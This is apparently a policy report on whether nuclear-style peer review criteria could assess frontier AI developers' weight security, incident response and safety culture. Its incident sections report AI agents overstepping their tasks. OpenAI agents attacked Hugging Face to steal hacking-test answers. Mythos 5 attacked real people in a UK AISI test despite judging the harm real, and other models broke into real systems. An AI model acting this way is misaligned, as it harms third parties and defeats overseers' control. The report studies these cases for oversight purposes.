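Each level has benchmark measures that a company should have in place. Irregular, a security firm whose chief executive co-wrote the report, calls these benchmarks "preliminary" in its summary, *Securing AI Model Weights*. Nevo and colleagues thought companies could not yet reach level 5 and would need help from the national security community to do so.

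The 2026 report on training methods has five similar levels, and RAND describes that framework as "descriptive rather than prescriptive". The levels give companies a shared vocabulary, but no recognised scheme certifies a company against them. *Closing the AI Security Gap* gives an outsider's estimate that frontier companies are at roughly level 3.

### What developers have promised

By December 2025, 11 of the 12 safety frameworks that METR compared covered the security of model weights. The frameworks differ on how strong that security should be at each capability threshold. The table's Anthropic row comes from the version of the company's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July, and the other rows come from METR's comparison.

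| Developer | At a lower danger threshold | At a higher one |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | RAND level 2 for models that help with hacking or with biological and similar weapons | Level 3 for models that greatly speed up AI research; level 4 for models that automate it, as a recommendation to the whole field |
| Anthropic | Its own "ASL-3" protections for models that help make known types of chemical or biological weapon | At least ASL-3 for models that help design new ones; roughly RAND level 4 as a recommendation to the whole industry |
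| Microsoft | Protection against most cybercrime groups and insiders | The "highest level" of safeguards, which needs further work |
| OpenAI | Six areas of practice, such as access management and auditing | Additional safeguards during development, with no details |
| Meta | Access for a core research team only | Access for a small number of experts, with protection as far as is feasible and "commercially practicable" |

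Google DeepMind and Anthropic chose different levels of security for a similar danger. Under an earlier version of Anthropic's policy, ASL-3 security was meant to stop organised criminals, corporate spies and most other attackers, including the company's own employees. That is close to RAND's level 3, while Google DeepMind recommended level 2. For the rest of the industry, Anthropic recommends only precautions against "opportunistic theft" at this threshold, which is closer to Google DeepMind's recommendation.

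The same level number can mean different things at different companies. G42, a developer in the United Arab Emirates, has its own four security levels, and its level 2 is already meant to keep out state-sponsored thieves. A reviewer told only that a company was "at level 2" could therefore badly misjudge its defences.

Few of the frameworks state what a company has already achieved. In 2025, xAI stated that its security was sufficient to stop "a motivated non-state actor" from stealing critical information about its models. Anthropic has said since 2025 that its ASL-3 protections are in place.

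None of the five companies in the table makes a firm unilateral promise to keep out a determined state. Anthropic's reason is that if one developer paused to build stronger protections while the others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace. Since February 2026 its policy has therefore separated what Anthropic will do regardless of what others do from what it recommends for everyone. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that Anthropic previously presented some of those recommendations as its own commitments. Google DeepMind similarly wrote that the field as a whole must take on level 4.

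This is a good argument for a common criterion, since a requirement that bound every developer at once would weaken the competitive reason for holding back. It doesn't show that anyone yet knows how to check compliance.

OpenAI's requirements were still changing in 2026. In its 2025 framework, the company said it expected to update the document before any model reached "Critical", its highest danger level. In August 2026, while it was still rewriting the framework, OpenAI announced that its forthcoming Astra model may have reached that level for hacking, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI reported that it was already monitoring all of Astra's work as an agent, including during training and evaluation, so that staff could interrupt dangerous activity.

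### Securing the tests themselves

UK AISI's experience shows that even specialists had not settled how to secure evaluations. It had given agents internet access in its hacking tests because a real attacker would have it. After some agents misused that access, several of its teams spent weeks tightening security with support from the National Cyber Security Centre, the UK's technical authority on cyber security. On 1 October 2026, UK AISI said it could resume most of its evaluations and described the work so far as a first phase.

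UK AISI had studied this kind of problem for months. In March, it published a benchmark that tests whether agents can break out of a sandbox, an isolated environment for running risky software. In April, it reported that an agent inside one of its own sandboxes had identified the institute by name and inferred the identity of one of the human operators, despite countermeasures. If a body with this expertise added real-time monitoring only after an incident, a reviewer should not assume that commercial developers had it earlier.

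Security specialists also disagree about whether these tests should have internet access. For a generation they have isolated sandboxes so that the software inside can't damage anything outside (The Next Web, 2026). Those who want controlled access, including Irregular, the firm whose chief executive co-wrote RAND's levels, argue that a sealed test may underestimate what a model can do. Irregular's own mistakes have shown the risk, since its misconfigurations let models reach the internet during some evaluations, according to Insurance Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026).

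A criterion that banned internet access would take a side in this dispute, and might make the tests less informative. A reviewer could instead ask who approved the access, who watches the agent while it runs, and who can cut the connection. It is less clear how fast those people must react. OpenAI aims to alert its safety teams to worrying behaviour within 30 minutes, but an agent can do a lot of damage in that time.

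### Checking a level without attacking the system

A reviewer can verify many individual controls without attacking the system. She can inspect the settings, sample the access logs, or ask an engineer to start copying a model and watch where the system stops him. These checks show that the listed measures exist and work as designed. A RAND level is a stronger claim, because it means an attacker of a given strength would probably fail. To check that, someone has to attack the system, or the reviewer has to trust that the list is complete.

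Up to level 3, a developer can test its security by hiring a red team with roughly the skills of a criminal group. If the team gets in, the developer has clearly fallen short. A failed attempt is weaker evidence than it seems. If five independent attempts all fail, the chance of success per attempt could still be as high as 45%, the upper limit at 95% confidence (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). Bringing that limit below 5% would take 59 failures in a row. Real attempts are also not independent, since a sensible company repairs each weakness before the next attempt.

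An ordinary red team cannot imitate the attackers at levels 4 and 5, because it cannot lawfully threaten an employee's family or tamper with equipment before delivery, as a state can. A government agency could simulate some of these attacks, so checking level 4 would probably require its help.

The problem of showing secrets to a rival's staff is most serious in security reviews, because those secrets include the weak points in the company's defences. RUSI, a British defence and security institute, has proposed common terms and a matrix of access and risk for outsiders who test frontier models (RUSI, 2026). A peer-review body would need similar rules for its own staff before it asked to examine a company's security.

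There is also no published evidence that companies at a higher RAND level have fewer models stolen. Such evidence would be hard to collect because there are few frontier developers, nobody has certified their levels, and a skilled thief may leave no trace. Ordinary controls, such as requiring a second proof of identity at login, have a much longer record across many companies. But that record mostly covers attacks by criminals, so it provides little evidence of how well the same controls would work against a state.

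Security is therefore the most mature area only at the lower levels, where reviewers can draw on recognised standards and experienced auditors. At level 4 and above, it is less ready for a written criterion than the procedure for running an automated safety test is.

### A criterion for criminals and one for states

A criterion that reviewers could assess now might read:

> The developer keeps a current list of every place that holds the weights of its most capable models, and of everyone who can copy or run those models before release, including contractors. No one can copy the weights out alone. Independent experts attack these protections at least once a year, and the developer tracks each weakness they find until its staff fix it.

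Developers say they already do much of this. OpenAI's listed controls on access to weights include approval by several people. Microsoft restricts who can reach the weights of its most capable models and uses outside red teams where appropriate. Anthropic's earlier policy called for independent testing and for equivalent protection wherever a partner runs its models.

Two teams of reviewers should usually agree on whether a company meets this criterion, because they can compare the list with the access logs and test the copying controls. The criterion isn't tied to any particular attack, so it should remain useful as thieves change their methods. The evidence that it prevents harm comes mainly from ordinary information security.

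A criterion for states is not ready:

> The developer's security meets RAND level 4, so a standard operation by a leading state hacking agency would probably fail to steal the weights of its most capable model.

The companies have not agreed to meet this level individually, and a peer-review team could not tell whether a company had met it. Existing outside checks would not show this either. Anthropic plans to commission a third-party review about once a year, but the review will cover whether the company followed its procedures, "not substantive outcomes".

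The document should still cover protection against states, because some of the necessary defences take years to build, and a developer that designs a data centre without them may be unable to add them later. Following INPO's hierarchy of objectives and criteria, the body could adopt protection against states as a performance objective now, ask each developer what it is building towards that goal, and add criteria once a government agency can help test them.

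## Whether incident response and safety culture can be assessed

Security measures and safety tests sometimes fail, so reviewers also need to know how a company responds to a failure and whether its staff would have felt able to warn of it. INPO assesses both. AI developers could copy most of INPO's system for learning from incidents, although the new AI laws cover little more than the first step of that system. INPO's assessments of safety culture, the shared values and habits that determine whether people put safety ahead of other goals, are harder to copy because the evidence behind them comes from dozens of similar nuclear plants.

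### How one plant's mistake reaches the others

In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, but they found the problem in time. The warning never reached the operators at Three Mile Island, who made the same mistake when a relief valve stuck open there eighteen months later.

INPO set up the Significant Event Evaluation and Information Network (SEE-IN) to prevent a repeat. It works roughly like this:

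1. Plants report events, including ones that hurt nobody.
2. INPO's analysts pick out the events that are serious or keep recurring, and work out the causes.
3. INPO sends the lessons to every plant. For the most important ones it writes a Significant Operating Experience Report, which contains recommendations.
4. Each plant works out how the recommendations apply to its own equipment and procedures, and acts on them.
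5. INPO's evaluators check on a later visit what the plant did.

Plants also recheck their own work. In its 2005 guideline, INPO wanted them to check both that a change had been made and that it still served its purpose. For example, a plant might rewrite a procedure after a valve failure at another plant, then hire operators who never learn why the new step is there. INPO also wanted people planning a job to hear about the plant's own near misses on similar work in time for the information to help.

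The last step gives managers a reason to act on the recommendations rather than just read them, because they know an experienced visitor will eventually ask about any they ignore.

### What counts as an AI incident

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) requires large frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or sooner if someone is in imminent danger (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025). New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, allows 72 hours. Illinois has a similar law, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares all three.

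SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone accesses, alters or steals a model's weights without permission, and death or injury results.
- A catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm. Staff of a California Assembly committee summarised catastrophic risks as those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.
- The developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results.
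- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to bring out such behaviour.

The first three categories apply only after someone has been harmed. Legislators added this requirement to some of the categories late in the process, according to a later committee analysis (California Assembly, 2025).

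The definition leaves out incidents such as OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a state hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. About 700 of OpenAI's agents took part and tried to steal the answers to a hacking test, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. KQED reported that Hugging Face counted more than 17,000 automated actions. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue that relies on news reports and company disclosures, lists the attack as incident 1604. INPO would also want to hear about the nuclear equivalent, a safety system that failed without injuring anyone.

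The OECD's incident monitor separates incidents, in which an AI system has caused harm, from hazards, in which it plausibly could. A peer-review body should collect both, because near misses are far more common than disasters and reviewers can learn the same lessons from them.

Both the 15-day and the 72-hour deadlines are short enough for a regulator to act on, but SB 53's deadline runs only from when the developer discovers the incident, so a company that never searches its records can meet any deadline of this kind. Anthropic found an incident in August 2026 that had happened in January.

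SB 53 also does little to help developers learn from each other's incidents. Reports are exempt from California's public records law. The state may share them with legislators, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but the list does not include rival developers. From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised summary each year, which may reveal trends but is unlikely to be detailed enough for an engineer to know what to fix. So far, the useful detail about the Hugging Face attack has come from OpenAI and outside investigators, who published it without any order from the state.

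SB 53 may change soon. In August, OpenAI called for it to "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). The next month, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered new safety rules that revived parts of a bill he had vetoed two years earlier, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) say California still has to decide, among other things, how to sort incident information. They want the state to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

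### The incident at the UK AI Security Institute

UK AISI published a detailed account of its July 2026 test, in which AI agents acted against real people outside their assignment. It did so even though SB 53 did not apply to the test, since UK AISI is a government tester, not a developer.

According to the *Incident Report* (2026) from UK AISI, the behaviour began on 25 July and UK AISI's security team noticed unusual outgoing data on the morning of 28 July. Within about an hour, staff had stopped every run of the test, isolated the machines and cut off internal access to the most capable models. UK AISI then warned the affected parties, paused its riskiest hacking tests and disclosed the incident publicly on 4 August, a week after the discovery.

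The test involved seven models and 122 runs. Agents went beyond their task in ten of these runs, taking 19 actions in total. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. UK AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but said that in several cases alert people had prevented it, rather than any technical barrier.

UK AISI blamed its own decisions as well as the models. It had not reconsidered the agents' internet access quickly enough as models improved. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to conclude that no permitted solution existed. Nobody had told the agents what they must not do online. UK AISI also searched about 40,000 transcripts of earlier tests for similar behaviour (iTnews, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*).

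In a brief first public response, Anthropic said the incident showed "the need for a broader conversation" about testing agents safely, and promised its own investigation (Axios, *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing*, 2026). Anthropic and UK AISI published separate analyses on 23 October.

Anthropic and UK AISI agreed on the basic facts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 overstepped in nine of its 43 runs, which matches UK AISI's count once the single GPT-5.6 Sol run is added. Both also found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), they disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of better training or because they realised they were being tested.

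In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues at UK AISI replayed the situation in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were part of the test, but it also attacked in cases where, if the researchers asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. They recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model says it believes nothing is real.

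On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three cases in which its models had broken into real systems during tests. It described them as closer to operational failures because the models kept saying they were in a simulation. After a longer investigation, Anthropic (2026) withdrew that explanation. It concluded that the models had tended to disregard evidence that the systems were real, and that it should not have made such strong claims based only on what a model said it believed.

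Two competent teams can agree within days on what an agent did and when staff stopped it, but may still disagree about the cause three months later. Incident reports should therefore record what happened separately from why it happened. Requiring a root cause within 72 hours would mostly produce guesses. INPO's practice of leaving the site before writing its findings would suit AI incidents well.

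### How lessons have spread so far

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, prompting Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three of its four incidents. The fourth, from January, was in a set of transcripts that Anthropic had missed and came across in August while gathering material for METR. It then widened the search to 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

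OpenAI's report led Anthropic to problems it had not known about, which is good evidence that sharing incidents helps. But this happened because OpenAI chose to publish and Anthropic chose to look. Under INPO's system, a reviewer would have asked every developer what it had done after 21 July.

All four Anthropic incidents happened in tests built by the same outside partner, as The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* points out. A shared supplier can introduce the same fault at several companies, just as one manufacturer can supply the same faulty valve to several reactors. No single developer is well placed to spot such a pattern, so detecting it would be easier for a body that collected reports from all of them.

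Some lessons have already changed how others work. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) lists practices that Anthropic asked every organisation testing its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to adopt. One is to confirm that a task has a permitted solution before giving it to an agent. Another is to state limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than describe the test, since the description may turn out to be false.

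UK AISI built a new simulated test from the summer's incidents and gave it to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before the model's public release. UK AISI reports in *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) that the model made unsanctioned attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models did. The test came only two months after an incident that mainly involved a model from one of OpenAI's competitors.

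Developers also have a private channel. In 2025 the Frontier Model Forum announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The agreement corresponds to the third step of INPO's system but does not provide the fifth, in which an outsider checks what each recipient did with the information.

### How far outside investigators could look

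OpenAI and Anthropic both asked METR to investigate, on different terms. OpenAI invited METR and another research group, Redwood Research, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). They produced 91 pages on that week. OpenAI's own report traced the behaviour back to May, more than two months before the attack (CyberScoop). The outside investigators were therefore better placed to explain how the attack unfolded than why nobody had stopped the behaviour in the preceding weeks.

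Anthropic gave METR transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and allowed its employees to share confidential information. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks, and the parties can extend it. These terms are much closer to what a peer-review team would need.

### A criterion for learning from incidents

An INPO-style criterion might read:

> The developer records every case in which a model acts outside its assigned limits, including cases that harm nobody. It searches past records for similar cases and shares what it learns with other developers. It also decides whether incidents reported by other developers or testers could happen in its own work, and records what it changed in response.

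Practitioners seem to agree on the substance of incident response. UK AISI, Anthropic and OpenAI have all published accounts of their own failures, and the US agencies' October guidance on incident response covers some of the same points. Practitioners agree less on what counts as an incident. The phrase "outside its assigned limits" is broad enough to include an agent that reads a single file beyond those limits, so a developer would need to separate the trivial cases from the rest, as INPO's analysts do.

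Two teams of reviewers should usually reach the same finding on whether a company followed the process. They could pick three incidents from other companies and ask to see the dated decisions and changes that resulted. They would agree less often on whether the company had found the true cause.

Anthropic's discovery of its own incidents shows that a shared report can uncover hidden problems, though it is too early to say whether fewer incidents will follow. The criterion should stay valid between reviews because it does not depend on how a particular model misbehaves. More detailed guidance may take longer. NIST has planned separate work on attacks against AI systems and on AI misuse and malfunction, and was still asking at a workshop whether existing guidance was enough.

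### Ten traits of a healthy culture

In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse, the same plant where the valve had stuck in 1977, found that leaking acid had eaten a hole in the reactor's steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. The NRC had regarded the plant as a good performer. Managers had put off inspections and tolerated signs of the leak for years while keeping the reactor running.

INPO responded with a set of principles for safety culture in 2004, and about eight years later developed them into *Traits of a Healthy Nuclear Safety Culture*. The ten traits fall into three groups:

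- What individuals do: they take personal responsibility for safety, question what looks wrong, and communicate about safety.
- What managers do: they show by their own actions that safety comes first, make decisions carefully, and maintain respect and trust.
- How the organisation works: it keeps learning, finds and fixes problems, lets people raise concerns without fear, and plans and controls its work.

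Reviewers judge these traits through surveys, interviews and observation. A staff survey shows where opinions differ, for example between managers and night-shift maintenance workers. Interviews help explain the differences. Observation shows whether people do what they told the interviewer they do. If nearly everyone agrees in the survey that they would stop an unsafe job, but reviewers see a supervisor dismiss a technician's doubt, the observation counts for more.

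INPO's 2005 guideline says a high-performing organisation "believes the least positive performance feedback", so a reviewer could ask which of several conflicting reports managers acted on. It also links staff's willingness to report problems to whether they see those problems fixed, which a reviewer could check too.

### Culture scores and plant performance

In *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance in U.S. nuclear power operations* (2014), Morrow, Koves and Barnes compared the results of a staff survey on safety culture at 63 nuclear sites with measures of how those sites performed. Sites with better survey scores tended to perform better in the same period. The link with later performance was less certain.

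The weaker result matters most to a reviewer, who wants a warning before something breaks. A link within the same period could just mean that people at a troubled plant know about its problems and answer the survey accordingly. The study supports using survey scores to decide where to look more closely, but not to predict problems.

Repeating the study for AI would be difficult because there are so few companies. With 63 sites, a correlation of about 0.25 is statistically significant at the usual 5% level. With the 12 companies that published safety frameworks in 2025, the correlation would have to be about 0.58, and with only the three founders of the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI, it would have to be above 0.99.

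Researchers could partly get around this by comparing teams inside each company, for example to see whether teams with poor scores take longer to deal with safety warnings. They would also need new questions. Asking how often colleagues skip steps makes sense for reactor operators, who have written procedures for most tasks, but a researcher training a new kind of model may have no such procedure.

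The evidence supporting INPO's survey comes from reactors and does not carry over to AI companies. Few of the outside AI assessments that Brundage and colleagues examined looked at safety culture, so anyone validating a survey for AI developers would have little earlier work to build on.

### What outsiders know about AI companies

Internal auditors check a company's controls and report to its board rather than to the managers whose work they check. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* found little evidence, as of December 2025, that auditors or outside assessors checked how AI developers govern themselves or whether they follow their safety frameworks. The paper rates governance audits as cheaper than model audits. The European Union's code of practice already requires developers that sign it to assign responsibility for this kind of checking, but lets them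 decide how to organise it.

An internal audit can show that a safety concern reached the right committee, but it will probably miss concerns that engineers decided not to raise.

Whistleblower channels are meant to catch those. SB 53 requires large developers to provide an anonymous channel, but its legal protection covers only employees whose job is to manage the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) describes how legislators removed contractors late in the process and weakened the law in other ways. An engineer on another team who notices something alarming may therefore have less protection than the safety staff.

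The number of reports is also hard to interpret. Staff may not use a channel because they have no concerns, because they tell their managers directly, or because they are afraid. Reviewers would learn more by asking a random sample of employees whether they know how to use the channel, and by checking how long the company took to answer the last few reports.

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The letter shows that many people in the industry are worried enough about its speed to say so under their own names. But it concerned government policy, not conditions at any one company, and the signatories were not a random sample. Some senior leaders at Anthropic also signed, so signing there is little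 evidence of whether a junior employee could safely contradict a manager.

Axios reported on 24 November that many Anthropic and OpenAI employees no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely, and that some thought training should stop (*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*). OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back, and that keeping a model internal did not make it safe.

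This report is stronger evidence than the letter of what staff think about their employers' models. But it doesn't show what share of staff hold these views, which teams they work in, whether they had told their managers about their doubts, or what the managers did in response. A questioning attitude is one of INPO's ten traits, so widespread doubt could be a sign of a healthy culture, but it would be a bad sign if staff were telling reporters things they dared not say at work.

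### Behaviour that reviewers could check

A company's decisions to give up time or money are better evidence of its culture than opinions are. Anthropic says it froze all changes to its main training environments for about a month in April 2026, after faulty environments started to appear faster than staff could fix them. It flagged more than 10% of the environments and reinstated them only after repairs. It also reports that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed automated warnings as false alarms and left flawed environments in use.

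INPO's evaluators would have many questions about both cases, such as who proposed the freeze, whether anyone resisted it, and whether the reviewers who dismissed the warnings were careless or under pressure to keep training on schedule. Anthropic does not answer these questions in its account, and a peer reviewer who relied on it would have only the company's version. Interviews with the staff involved would help, provided they could speak in confidence to peer reviewers who might work for a competitor.

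Safety culture gets a mixed result on the maturity tests. Few people in the industry would openly reject the ten traits, but it is easy to agree with a phrase such as "questioning attitude", and companies may differ a great deal on when an employee should be able to halt a training run. Reviewers could probably agree on whether a halt took place and how the company treated the person who asked for it, but they would be much less likely to agree on whether the culture as a whole deserved a 2 or a 3. The evidence that a good culture reduces harm comes from other industries and is mostly correlational. A criterion about raising concerns should outlast many generations of models, but a reviewer's finding can go out of date quickly if the company doubles its staff or changes its leaders.

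A peer-review body could therefore write criteria for specific behaviours now, such as whether staff can stop work and whether managers answer concerns. It should leave out an overall culture score. If an insurer or regulator relied on such a score, managers would have a reason to coach staff on the survey, and the people with the most to report would have more reason to keep quiet.

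## What happened when outsiders scored AI developers

Several groups have already scored AI developers against written criteria, mainly using what the companies publish. Their scorecards are small tests of whether anyone can write such criteria and whether different people applying them reach the same result.

### Sixty-five criteria for twelve companies

The most detailed trial comes from SaferAI, a French non-profit that works on AI risk management. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' safety frameworks against 65 criteria in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They took the criteria from an earlier proposal that adapted risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power to AI. Several of them had helped write that proposal.

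The criteria fall into four areas, each counting for a quarter of the total. Risk identification covers how a company finds dangers. Risk analysis and evaluation covers how much risk it will accept and how it would know it was near that limit. Risk treatment covers security, safeguards and monitoring. Risk governance covers who decides, who can object and who checks.

A framework scores 0% on a criterion it does not mention and 100% on one it meets in exemplary fashion, with steps at 10, 25, 50, 75 and 90%. A firm promise scores higher than a phrase such as "we may consider".

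| Area | Median | Best company | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 16% | OpenAI, 32% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | OpenAI, 28% | 39% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | Anthropic, 41% | 54% |
| Risk governance | 20% | Anthropic, 49% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | Anthropic, 34% | 54% |

The peer ceiling is the score a company would get if it matched the best mark any of the twelve companies received on each criterion. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, and eight companies scored 20% or less. The companies did best on rules for deciding whether to develop or release a model, where ten scored at least 50%. They did very poorly on looking for dangers that nobody has listed yet, where nine scored 0%, and on measures against losing control of a model, where the median score was 6%.

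One researcher gave the first marks in three of the areas and another did so for governance. Two more then reviewed every mark, and the team kept revising the marks until few disagreements remained. Stelling and colleagues published their reasoning for all 780 marks, so anyone can challenge them. However, they do not report how often two people marking separately reached the same score, which the second maturity test requires. They also disclose that SaferAI helped G42 write its framework, which came third with 24%.

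### How one officer earned Anthropic 75%

One governance criterion is that "the company has an executive risk officer with sufficient resources". Under the marking notes, this officer should be a senior manager who advises and oversees, and who has enough staff. The officer should ensure that risk management runs properly but should not be a "risk owner" (someone who makes the decisions about a risk).

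Under Anthropic's May 2025 framework, a Responsible Scaling Officer approved relevant training and deployment decisions and oversaw how the company carried out the policy, including whether it had enough resources. Stelling and colleagues gave Anthropic 75% on this criterion, noting that the framework left unclear whether the officer made decisions or challenged other people's. OpenAI scored 0%.

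The criterion makes up a sixth of the "advisory and challenge" group, which makes up a fifth of governance, which makes up a quarter of the total. It is therefore worth at most 0.83 points out of 100, and Anthropic's score of 75% on it added about 0.6 points to the company's overall score.

A stricter scorer could have given Anthropic less than 75%, because an officer who approves deployments closely resembles a risk owner. The same position also helped Anthropic earn 50% on a separate criterion that asks for clearly defined risk owners. Lowering the 75% to 50% would have reduced Anthropic's overall score by only 0.2 points. But Anthropic led OpenAI by only about one point, so five disagreements of that size, all in the same direction, could have eliminated its lead.

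### Having a commitment and having a good one

METR made a simpler comparison of the same twelve frameworks in December 2025. It recorded which of nine common elements each one contains but did not score quality. Comparing its findings with SaferAI's scores shows how much the results depend on how the criteria are worded.

| Subject | Frameworks that include it, according to METR | Scores from Stelling and colleagues |
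|---|---|---|
| Capability elicitation | 7 | The same seven companies scored 25–90%; the other five scored 0% |
| When and how often to test | 9 | Seven companies scored 10% or less |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | No company scored above 50% |
| Accountability | 12 | The median for governance as a whole was 20% |

On the first subject, the two organisations agree completely on which companies say anything useful. This agreement is encouraging, but the check is not fully independent because Stelling and colleagues cite METR's comparison.

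METR checked whether companies had a timetable for testing, which could include testing before release. SaferAI wanted companies to repeat their tests at fixed intervals and also after set increases in the computing power used for training. OpenAI, Meta and Amazon all passed METR's check but scored 0% on SaferAI's.

METR also counts Google DeepMind's framework as containing conditions for halting development, but SaferAI gave it only 10% on a criterion that asks for a clear commitment to pause and a process for doing it. If a reviewer reports only that a company "has a pause policy", readers can't tell whether the policy merely lists conditions for halting or also meets SaferAI's criterion.

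### Do the rankings agree?

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers much more than safety frameworks. The institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, assessed nine companies in July on 37 indicators in six areas. Its staff collected company documents, benchmark results and news reports, and sent the companies a survey, which five answered. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades in the areas they knew. Each expert decided how to weight the indicators within an area, and the institute averaged the grades.

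Five companies appear in both scorecards. The table also includes their overall grades from the institute's previous edition, published in December 2025, and their latest grades for safety frameworks alone.

| Developer | Stelling and colleagues | Index, December 2025 | Index, July 2026 | Index, July 2026, frameworks only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | C+ | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ | C | C+ |
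| Meta | 21% | D | D+ | C- |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C | C | C |
| xAI | 16% | D | F | D |

Anthropic ranked first and OpenAI second on both scorecards. Their rankings differ most on Meta, which came third of these five in SaferAI's study but last in the December index, just behind xAI. By July, Meta had passed xAI but was still behind Google DeepMind.

Most of the difference probably comes from the assessments using different evidence. Stelling and colleagues read only the frameworks, and they credit Meta's with more explicit commitments on modelling risks and monitoring released models. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), frameworks make up only one of six equally weighted areas. The others cover things like published safety research and outside testing, where Google DeepMind does better. The frameworks that SaferAI scored were already public by 8 November, the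 index's cutoff for evidence, so timing does not explain the December result.

The ranking also depends on how the areas are weighted, because the scores are so close. SaferAI weights its four areas equally, which is reasonable, but other reasonable weights would change the order. If risk treatment counted for 40% of the total and the other areas for 20% each, Google DeepMind would score 21.8% and Meta 21.0%, reversing their order. If risk identification and risk analysis counted for 30% each and the other two areas for 20% each, OpenAI would narrowly overtake Anthropic.

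The effect of the criteria is harder to isolate. For its frameworks area, the institute used SaferAI's indicators and evidence, but its own panel did the grading and put Google DeepMind above Meta. Companies had revised their frameworks by then, so the panel may have been reacting to new documents rather than judging the old ones differently. Separating these causes would require two panels to grade the same documents independently. The institute also keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell how closely its experts agreed.

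Some of the index's indicators would make poor criteria for peer review. One records whether a company answered the institute's own survey. Another records whether it endorsed an October 2025 call to prohibit developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it would be safe and controllable. A company may refuse to sign because it disagrees with the policy, so a refusal is little evidence of how carefully it runs its tests.

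### What matches the ISO standards

The comparison by Ziosi and colleagues, published in October 2025 and led from the University of Oxford, sets five companies' frameworks beside international standards, including ISO 31000 on general risk management, ISO/IEC 23894 on AI and ISO 14971 on medical devices. It gives no scores. Three of its authors worked at SaferAI, and one of them also co-wrote the 65-criteria study. Agreement between these projects is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between unconnected groups would be.

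Under the standards, an organisation identifies its risks, analyses them, compares the results with what it considers acceptable, and then acts. AI developers follow much the same order, from listing dangers to adding safeguards. Both also make senior people responsible and call for periodic updates.

AI developers use "evaluation" to mean a test, while the ISO standards use "risk evaluation" to mean deciding, after the analysis is done, whether a risk is acceptable. A reviewer from the medical device industry who heard that a developer had "completed its evaluations" might wrongly conclude that it had already judged the risk acceptable.

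The standards define risk levels by the likelihood and severity of harm. In aviation, for example, the limit for catastrophic failures is less than one per billion flight hours, or about one in 114,000 years of continuous flying by a single aircraft. AI frameworks contain little about likelihood and leave unclear whether the same danger level means the same amount of risk for hacking as for biological weapons. Under the standards, organisations should also provide enough resources for risk management and admit the limits of their knowledge, which most frameworks leave vague or omit.

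Some of the frameworks' contents have no clear counterpart in the general standards:

- Quick tests for early signs of a dangerous ability, which trigger a deeper assessment.
- Procedures for reporting serious incidents.
- Tests that give the model the kind of extra tools that people are likely to build around it later.

The standards also rarely include tests or attempted attacks by outsiders. More fundamentally, they start from a product's purpose and setting, which a general-purpose model lacks. A review body could copy the standards' sequence of steps but would still have to write most of the AI-specific detail.

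### Similar words, different practice

Nine of the twelve frameworks set capability thresholds, according to METR, but similar thresholds can work differently. For biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI measures a model's help against the tools available in 2021, while Google DeepMind measures it against a world without generative AI. Meta asks whether the model would "uniquely enable" an attack. If a rival had already released an equally capable model, Meta might decide that its own was below the threshold when the other two would not.

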